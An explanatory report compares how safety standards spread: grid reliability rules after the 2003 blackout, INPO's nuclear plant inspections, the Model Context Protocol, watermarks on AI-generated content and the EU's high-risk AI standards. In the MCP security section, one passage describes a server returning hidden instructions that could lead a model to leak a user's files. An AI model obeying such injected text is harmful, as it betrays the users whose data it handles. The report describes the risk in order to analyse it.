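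The companies needed common rules because a grid works as one machine. When a line fails, its load shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. NERC's central rule required operators to run the system so that it could survive the loss of any single line or power plant, and to restore that margin within 30 minutes of a loss. To comply, an operator may have to buy power from a costlier plant nearby or, in an emergency, cut off some of its own customers to protect everyone else's.

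Utilities could accept such costs while most were local monopolies that passed them on to their customers. In the 1990s they began competing to sell power, which gave them more reason to cut costs. A task force advising the energy secretary recommended mandatory rules in 1998, but Congress had not passed them by the summer of 2003.

### The 2003 blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the system could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures at 3:05 that afternoon. Within the hour, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. Its alarm system had also broken down, so operators did not realise how weak the network around Cleveland and Akron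 had become. Another major line failed just before 4:06, and by 4:12 much of the northeastern grid had split into isolated pieces.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*, the blackout affected eight states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. FirstEnergy's customers and neighbours bore most of that cost, while the company alone would have paid for more tree trimming.

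NERC's investigators found seven breaches of its rules. FirstEnergy committed four of them:

- It did not return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- It did not warn neighbouring systems.
- It did not use its software for working out what the next failure would do.
- Its monitoring equipment was not good enough to alert its operators.

MISO, the organisation that coordinated the grid in much of the Midwest, committed two more violations by working with outdated data and failing to alert other coordinators. MISO and its neighbour PJM were jointly responsible for the last violation, because they had no joint procedure for handling trouble near their common border.

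About an hour passed between the first line failure and the collapse, twice as long as the central rule allowed. If FirstEnergy had followed that rule, the blackout would probably have stayed small or not happened.

But the rules were also weak. NERC had no specific requirements for trimming trees, and other requirements were so vague that FirstEnergy could interpret them to allow its inadequate practices. NERC and the industry knew about the vagueness and had been slow to fix it. Audits were irregular, and a company that failed one had no obligation to correct anything. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the lax rules reflected on the member companies at least as much as on NERC's staff, because members voted on the standards and decided how far to support the audits. The most urgent of its 46 recommendations was to make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties.

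### Fines of up to a million dollars a day

Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of interstate power transmission, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in July 2006, as FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007) reports. Industry experts still draft the standards and companies still vote on them, but each one needs FERC's approval. FERC can also send a standard back, or order NERC to write one on a subject that the industry has avoided.

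In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed. It also required significant improvements to 56 of those 83, according to its *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), so it was willing to enforce rules it considered unfinished. FERC (2007) acknowledged in a statement that some people thought the voluntary system had been good enough, but argued that the blackout had shown the need for clear and enforceable standards. The 83 standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to ElectricNet's *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18* (2007).

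Fines on that scale can outweigh most of the savings from breaking a rule. Suppose a utility saves $2 million by not trimming trees near its lines and has a one in five chance of getting caught. A fine above $10 million would make the expected penalty larger than the savings, and NERC can impose one once a violation has lasted more than ten days. Most penalties are far smaller, but Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

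It is harder to show that the mandate has made the grid more reliable. From the start of enforcement to the end of 2025, no North American blackout matched the one in 2003, but such events are too rare for this to prove much. The blackouts of 1965 and 2003 came 38 years apart. If blackouts that large happen every 38 years on average, the chance of having none in those eighteen and a half years is about 60 percent, even if the mandate did nothing.

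Trends in smaller failures are more informative. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe. Transmission is the part of the system that failed in 2003, and the standards address it directly. However, equipment has also improved, and NERC is assessing an industry it regulates.

Power plants have been getting less dependable. Utility Dive reports that their forced outage rate, the share of capacity out of service because of breakdowns, rose to 9.2 percent in 2025 after rarely exceeding 8 percent before. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's latest annual assessment, the grid performed reliably in 2025 but with a shrinking margin for error. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC, said that demand was growing faster than supply and pointed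 to close calls such as Winter Storm Fern. The reliability standards can do little about a shortage of supply, because the 2005 law does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build a power plant.

Texas provides more direct evidence of what happens when precautions stay voluntary. After a freeze in 2011 disabled many power plants, federal and NERC staff recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down plants across the state, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. Compulsory cold-weather rules took effect in April 2023.

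### How INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants

One of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, two months after the commission reported.

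Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, describes the earlier industry as a set of independent baronies. After the accident, the companies understood that the worst-run plant could ruin all of them, and they also hoped to avoid tougher federal regulation. Financial ties alone had not made them cooperate. A 1975 law already required every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at another owner's plant, and insurers already inspected plants, but the owners created no common inspection body until after the meltdown.

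The most detailed public description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time INPO covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites, and it inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing their findings. They watched staff handle simulated emergencies and looked at management as well as machinery. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to just tick boxes.

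Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards it announced only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award. Another executive said that the ranking got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies might then lend that plant some of their staff.

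Grades also affected what a company paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their own plants and losses from long outages. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies, and it charged less to insure plants with good grades. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

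INPO also worked with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

INPO had less influence at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority, according to a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Its reputation for toughness comes mainly from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but little changed. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives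 lost their jobs in 1988.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran INPO, lists the main results in shorthand in a set of lecture slides (Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*):

| | Early 1980s | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity factor of a typical plant** | 63% | 92% |
| **Automatic emergency shutdowns per year at a typical plant** | 7 | 0 |
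| **Workers' collective radiation exposure (early 1980s = 6)** | 6 | 1 |

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all year. Reactors shut down automatically when sensors detect a problem, so a plant with few automatic shutdowns is usually running smoothly. Neither figure directly measures the risk of a meltdown, but poorly maintained plants tend to do badly on both.

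These are large improvements, and INPO was probably one of several causes. Many American reactors were new in the early 1980s, and plants tend to have more problems in their first years. Operators learned to refuel faster and less often. Some poor performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry average. When states began letting owners sell power at market prices, companies that were good at running reactors bought plants from less capable owners.

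The NRC also tightened its rules considerably after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits much of nuclear safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants, and to the regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. No country ran the same reactors under the same regulator without a body like INPO, so nobody can separate INPO's effect from those of regulation and protest with much confidence.

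Better operation also made money. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that raises its capacity factor from 63 to 92 percent earns about $100 million more a year. Much of INPO's advice must therefore have paid for itself many times over, which made it easier for members to accept than a typical safety standard. A company that adopts a costly precaution against a very rare disaster gets no such return in an ordinary year.

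### What INPO had that NERC lacked

INPO could see what its members were doing. Its inspectors spent two weeks inside each plant, had run similar plants, and earned industry salaries. Before 2003, NERC and its regional councils relied on occasional audits, and FirstEnergy's council had never independently reviewed the company's voltage limits.

It was also easier to gather 26 chief executives than to coordinate the roughly 140 organisations that controlled parts of the North American grid in 2003. Nuclear companies also had more to lose from another company's failure. Ellis notes that utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978 and that the industry cancelled 97, though falling demand forecasts and rising building costs caused many of the cancellations. Blackouts threatened grid companies less, because customers who are angry with their utility still buy electricity.

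Still, a shared reputation is not enough to make self-regulation work. In the chemical industry, one company's accident used to lower the share prices of others, and the companies responded with a joint safety programme called Responsible Care. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that these spillovers shrank after the programme began, but members' safety performance did not improve. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, also from Tuck, concludes that an effective programme needs, above all, a direct way to penalise members that break its rules.

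When political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash from coal-burning plants, an electric utility industry group offered a voluntary plan and the federal environmental agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The oil spill commission cites this case, along with a voluntary scheme under which investment banks assessed their own risks from 2004 until the financial crisis.

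A nuclear company that ignored INPO risked its insurance and its licence, while a utility that ignored NERC before 2007 risked no penalty under NERC's rules. The federal licence was probably the most important difference. At Peach Bottom, INPO pressed the owner for more than two years, but the owner's management changed only after the NRC had closed the plant. INPO did add something the regulator lacked, because its inspectors knew early how bad the plant was and its members could judge whether the recovery plan was credible.

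### Secrecy and dependence on the regulator

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak freely to inspectors. A nine-year legal fight over this policy with a group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader ended in 1993 with the reports still secret. Some who did not oppose nuclear power also argued for more openness. A review that the utilities themselves commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants. They rejected only that recommendation. In 1992 the National Research Council also proposed publicly identifying chronic poor performers.

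INPO gives 80 to 90 percent of plants one of its top two grades, but because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the plants deserve those grades or INPO is lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which monitors nuclear safety, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

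What happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio supports these doubts. In March 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had developed for years despite regular inspections by INPO and the NRC. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, and the NRC was still keeping it shut on the day of the 2003 blackout. Neither the weak system for policing grids nor the strong one for nuclear plants had caught the company's bad management.

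Keeping INPO's plant assessments confidential is easier to defend because the NRC can read them and publishes findings from its own inspections. Without an independent regulator, the same secrecy would leave the public with only the industry's word.

That arrangement works only if the regulator does its own checking. In 1996 POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, complained that the NRC had not verified 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made. Nukewatch, an anti-nuclear group, reports that critics call INPO "the shadow regulator" and objects to an NRC staff proposal to replace some federal inspections with self-assessments. Both groups are hostile to the industry, but they have identified a real risk. When self-regulation appears to work well, it becomes easier to cut the budget of the agency it depends on.

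INPO's admirers mostly agree that it needs the government. Ellis describes self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient". Rees and Neil Gunningham later argued that the continuing threat of tougher rules helps keep the system going. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted a similar body for drilling only if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

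### What AI companies could copy

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. The Oxford study concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety because they use the expertise and money of the companies that build the systems. It makes five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators. The consortia include the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded in 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency convened.

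Aviation shows that confidential reporting can be useful without a body like INPO. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies could share near misses this way at little cost, if someone outside the companies could see the reports.

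Copying INPO would be harder. AI companies resemble nuclear operators in that only a few are at the frontier, and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. But American utilities mostly served separate regions, ran very similar reactors, and had few trade secrets to protect from each other. Ellis considers these differences a large part of why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would learn very valuable trade secrets.

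The oil spill commission expected similar trouble when it proposed a safety institute for drilling. It warned that oil companies might be unwilling to reveal proprietary information to competitors, and that their executives would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside its main lobbying association, whereas INPO does no lobbying.

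Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor could solve part of the secrecy problem, though they would need to know as much as the people they inspect. The lack of federal licensing is a bigger obstacle. Nuclear operators listen to INPO partly because the NRC can close their plants, and frontier AI companies face no equivalent federal licensing agency. The planned AI standards body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers, but FINRA also operates under a federal regulator.

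### The dates

| | Power grid, United States |
|---|---|
| **Need documented** | 1965 |
| **First written standard** | About 1968, as voluntary rules |
| **Most of the market complying** | No good figures; audits before 2003 were too irregular to tell |
| **Mandate in force** | 18 June 2007 |

Grid reliability standards became mandatory almost 42 years after the 1965 blackout but less than four years after the 2003 blackout. Utilities had their own written rules for nearly all of that time. INPO opened about nine months after Three Mile Island, but it didn't show that it could help discipline a member until 1988, when Peach Bottom's executives lost their jobs.

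## AI agent protocols and labels on AI-generated content

AI companies have agreed on one important standard without a law or a licensing agency pushing them to cooperate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to other software, was one company's project in November 2024, and a year later that company's main rivals were jointly backing it. Marks that identify AI-generated images, audio and text have spread much more slowly. An industry group published a specification for them in 2022, but most of the image generators in a 2025 audit used no hidden mark. China and the European Union have since made marks compulsory.

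### What MCP does

An AI agent is a system that uses other software to carry out a task, such as booking a meeting. Developers used to write separate code for each combination of AI application and tool, so ten applications and 50 tools would need 500 connectors. If they all follow one protocol, each application and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 60. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the launch announcement from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives this duplicated work as the reason for the project.

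With a calendar, for example, MCP works like this:

1. The calendar's maker writes a small program called an MCP server.
2. The AI application connects to the server and receives a list of available actions, such as adding a meeting.
3. When the user asks for a meeting, the model picks an action and fills in the details, and the application sends the request.
4. The server adds the meeting and returns the result, which the model uses in its reply.

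On the day the first version was released, the programmer Willison (2024) noted that it worked with Claude's desktop app, which ran the servers on the user's own computer.

### How rivals came to share it

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024, when Soria Parra proposed the idea to a colleague. Anthropic released the protocol as open-source software on 25 November 2024. OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, and Google followed in April.

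OpenAI's decision to adopt MCP is a little surprising, because the company had by far the most chatbot users and market leaders often resist compatibility. But the network that mattered was the growing stock of tools. Adopting MCP let OpenAI use servers that other people had already written, much as carmakers that adopted Tesla's plug gained access to its chargers.

A company that builds on a competitor's protocol risks the competitor changing it to suit itself. Anthropic reduced that risk on 9 December 2025 by giving MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the supporters. But members do not all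 have equal influence. The Stack reports that eight companies each paid $350,000 for a say in the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects.

Downloads of MCP's software kits exceeded 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure overstates how many people use the kits. Requests to MCP tools are a more direct measure of use. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' requests in August 2026 were 98 times their January level.

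Most of the activity involves a few popular servers. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 servers and has install counts for 24,806 of them. Ten servers account for about 65 percent of those installs.

### Security came later

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added support for remote servers in March 2025, four months after launch, along with rules for authorization, which controls what a program may do on a user's behalf. In June 2026, it added a way for companies to manage these permissions centrally. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) lists stricter authorization among the main changes planned for the July 2026 version. By then, the largest AI companies had supported the protocol for more than a year.

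Authorization also leaves a serious risk. A server the user trusted enough to authorize may still be unsafe. It can return text that contains hidden instructions, and a model that follows them may leak the user's files. Many of the safety rules for connections came after the rules for making them work. This is unsurprising, because AI companies had a strong commercial reason to get connections working quickly, while much of the damage from a bad connection would fall on users and on people whose data those users hold.

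### Signed metadata and watermarks

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main specification for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. An image generator that follows the specification writes a short record stating that AI made the image, computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with the company's secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since.

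The signature makes the record hard to forge but does not stop anyone from removing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record out, so viewers can infer nothing from its absence. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that a valid record does not prove that a picture is truthful. For example, a signed photograph can show a staged event.

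A watermark is part of the content. In an image, it can be a pattern of pixel changes too small for people to see. In text, one method uses a secret key to mark half of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as favoured at each step, then makes the model choose favoured tokens slightly more often. Unmarked text should contain about 50 percent favoured tokens. The chance that 200 tokens of unmarked text include 130 or more favoured ones is less than one in 50,000.

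If someone rewrites half of that passage, the count falls to about 115, which unmarked text would reach by chance about one time in 50. A detector with that error rate would wrongly flag the work of many human writers. Short texts are even harder to classify. In a 20-token text, 13 favoured tokens is also 65 percent, but that happens by chance about one time in eight. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) conclude in *Watermarking* that no strong watermark can withstand a person who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it.

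### Who pays and who benefits

A company that marks its content as AI-generated may lose customers who want content that passes as human-made. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as voters who would otherwise believe a fake video. Marking is therefore mainly a safety standard, and each company can gain by letting the others do it.

Large companies have some reasons of their own to mark AI-generated content. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that training models on AI output can make them worse, so developers benefit from being able to recognise that output. Companies that also own social networks may be liable for spreading harmful fakes.

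Their audit of 50 widely used image generators fits this explanation. Nineteen, or 38 percent, put a machine-readable mark in at least some of their images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models did so, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Twelve generators used metadata, but only five of them followed C2PA. Eight generators used invisible watermarks. Nine added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription.

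Marks on AI-generated content do little for the public unless social media platforms detect them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies nine platforms that say they look for embedded signals. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten popular AI tools to four large platforms to test them (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Fifteen of the files carried detectable marks.

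| | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| **Instagram** | 14 of 17 |
| **TikTok** | 10 of 17 |
| **YouTube** | 5 of 8 |
| **X** | 7 of 17 |

The platforms also removed most of the marks, so anyone who downloaded a file and reposted it elsewhere would usually share it without its record. Signals that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors can read survived.

The same team examined 400 ordinary posts on subjects such as war and floods. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning fakes that could pass as authentic, and found a platform label on only 14 of them. These samples are small, but labelling has probably improved since an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which found that Instagram labelled just 14 percent of AI uploads.

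### The mandates

China has required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023. A compulsory national standard, in force since 1 September 2025, and the rules issued with it require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, plus metadata identifying the service that made the content. Platforms must check for this metadata and add their own label when they find it.

China uses its own metadata format, which could split the world's marks for AI-generated content into two systems. Rijsbosch and colleagues found an "AIGC" tag instead of C2PA records in files from the Chinese generators Kling and HappyHorse. Platforms labelled only one of seven Kling uploads, compared with all seven from Google's Gemini. But format alone doesn't explain the differences, because platforms labelled three of four uploads from HappyHorse and only four of seven from OpenAI, which uses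 C2PA.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) explains that providers must embed hidden disclosures and offer users visible ones. A 2025 amendment set the act's start date as 2 August 2026. From 2027, the amendment also bars large platforms from knowingly removing marks when they can avoid doing so, which rules covering only generators would not prevent.

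Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, audio, video and text. People who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose this, but personal use is exempt, which probably covers many social media users. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, though an amending law gave systems already on the market four more months (Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That period ended on 2 December, and providers that don't comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

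The Act leaves the choice of technique open. Independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026 (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026). Companies do not have to sign it, but the Commission promises that enforcement for those that do will focus on whether they follow the code (European Commission, *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). This gives them some of the certainty they would get from a harmonised standard.

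### Early evidence on compliance

The law's clearest effect so far is on text. Google began watermarking text voluntarily in 2024, but Anthropic announced a text watermark only in August 2026, to comply with the Act. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that several other major providers were making the same change. Critics worried that watermarks would make AI writing worse. One of the code's lead drafters replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

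*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's watermark also marks text the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Detecting the watermark therefore does not show that AI wrote the text.

Most readers cannot check for a watermark. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own secret key, so that a reader might have to try 100 detectors. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Article 50 does not require a shared test, an independent audit or a detector outside the providers' control. A company may therefore be able to comply with a mark that hardly anyone outside it can read. On the day the grace period ended, the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne (2026), in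 *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

It is too early to say how many smaller companies comply, because the September 2026 upload test covered only ten popular tools and older systems were still in their grace period. Many leading companies were already marking images before Article 50 applied, so the law is only partly responsible for the marks in those files.

### How far the comparison goes

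Incentives probably explain much of why AI companies adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) faster than marks on AI-generated content. A company that ignored MCP lost access to thousands of tools. Leaving content unmarked did a company little harm and might even have helped it keep some customers.

Marks are also technically harder than MCP. A mark has to survive editing, uploading and deliberate removal, while MCP connects programs whose makers both want them to connect. Anyone running an open model on their own computer may also be able to switch its watermark off. These difficulties explain much of the delay in marking text. They explain less of the delay for images, because adding metadata to an image file is easy, yet 31 of the 50 generators in the 2025 audit had neither metadata nor a detectable watermark. This comparison covers only two standards, and the large difference between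 them could have other causes, such as the small number of companies whose support MCP needed.

### The dates

| | Model Context Protocol | Marks on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| **Need documented** | November 2024 at the latest | 2019 at the latest, when Adobe began its content authenticity project |
| **First written standard** | November 2024 | January 2022, C2PA's first specification |
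| **Most of the market complying** | 2025, among the leading AI companies | Not by 2025 for image generators; no good figures since |
| **Mandate in force** | None | September 2025 for China's detailed standard; August 2026 in the EU, or December 2026 for older systems |

Anthropic's two largest rivals supported MCP within five months of its release. C2PA's specification had been public for more than four and a half years when Article 50 began to apply.

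## The European Union's standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or helping the police. Others are safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The EU wrote the required charging socket for phones into the law itself, but it left most of the detail for high-risk AI to standards committees, which missed two deadlines. The EU then postponed the rules, partly because the standards were not ready.

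### From a legal requirement to a standard

EU product-safety laws have divided the work in this way since 1985. For high-risk AI, the European Commission describes roughly these steps:

1. The AI Act sets broad requirements. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards. Its request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
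3. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. National standards bodies in 34 countries then collect comments on each draft, a stage known as the enquiry, and normally vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and can refuse to list it.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. An annex matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.
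6. A company that follows the listed standard gains the presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the company has broken the law must prove it.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers, but the Commission does not draft the standards. Once a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

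Companies can show that they meet the law without following a harmonised standard, but this is often not worth the risk. Suppose a company could design its own quality procedures for €100,000, with a 10 percent chance that a regulator later rejects them at a cost of €2 million. Its expected cost is €300,000. If following the standard costs €150,000 and cuts the chance of rejection to 1 percent, the expected cost falls to €170,000. Without a regulator, following the standard would cost €50,000 more than using the company's own procedures.

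### Two missed deadlines

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), lists a first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, both of which CEN and CENELEC missed.

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, and adopting it would have saved time. The Commission judged it unsuitable, mainly because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, for example, the employer risks a lawsuit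 or bad publicity, but the Act is concerned with the harm to the applicants.

JTC 21 therefore had to write much of its material from scratch, without an equivalent of the USB standards that had sped up work on the common phone charger. According to the JRC, even agreeing on which new standards to write, and on their scope, strained the committees' ability to make decisions. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

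In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and save the comments for the next version. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

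EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to arrive. CEN and CENELEC sent out the draft for comment in October 2025, and CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows formal approval closing on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its listing to 14 October.

The standard therefore took about 29 months to go from request to draft for comment, nine more to be adopted and three more to be listed. Drafting took up most of that time, so skipping the final vote can recover only a little of the delay. Quality management was probably also one of the easier subjects, since ISO already had general standards for it.

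As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development, so CEN and CENELEC seem unlikely to deliver all of them by the end of the year. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a listed standard addresses. EN 18286 helps a company show that it meets Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but not the requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

### The rules move to 2027 and 2028

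The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published a law postponing them, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems that are high-risk because of their use** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **Safety components in regulated products** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

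Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) says the Parliament approved it in June. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July.

According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were delayed because missing standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities would together have raised companies' costs too much to justify keeping the original date. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, and no later than the new dates. The final law makes the new dates the fixed start. This is a sensible change, because the original proposal would have given a company that disliked the rules a reason to slow down the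 committee writing the standards.

The postponement also gives companies more time to sell systems that won't have to meet the rules straight away. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling it under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. AI developers update their products often, so many of these exemptions may not last long.

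Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. She sees the underlying problem as the Act demanding too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, finishing the standards will make the rules clearer but not less burdensome.

### Procedures instead of safety limits

EN 18286 and the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, consist mainly of procedures, whereas some older safety and efficiency standards contained simple numbers, such as the EU's one-watt limit on standby power.

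CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 circulated for comment, applies to providers, meaning companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. Providers must identify which legal requirements apply, assign responsibilities, keep records and ensure that staff are competent. They also need procedures for testing, managing data, checking suppliers, controlling changes, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. According to the introduction, "quality" here can mean compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. A company with an excellent quality management system could therefore still sell a product that makes more mistakes than a competitor's.

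The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), goes into more detail about the product and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The provider first decides what level of risk is acceptable; the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider then identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimates the risks, reduces them, tests the system and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, it keeps collecting information and acts on what it learns.

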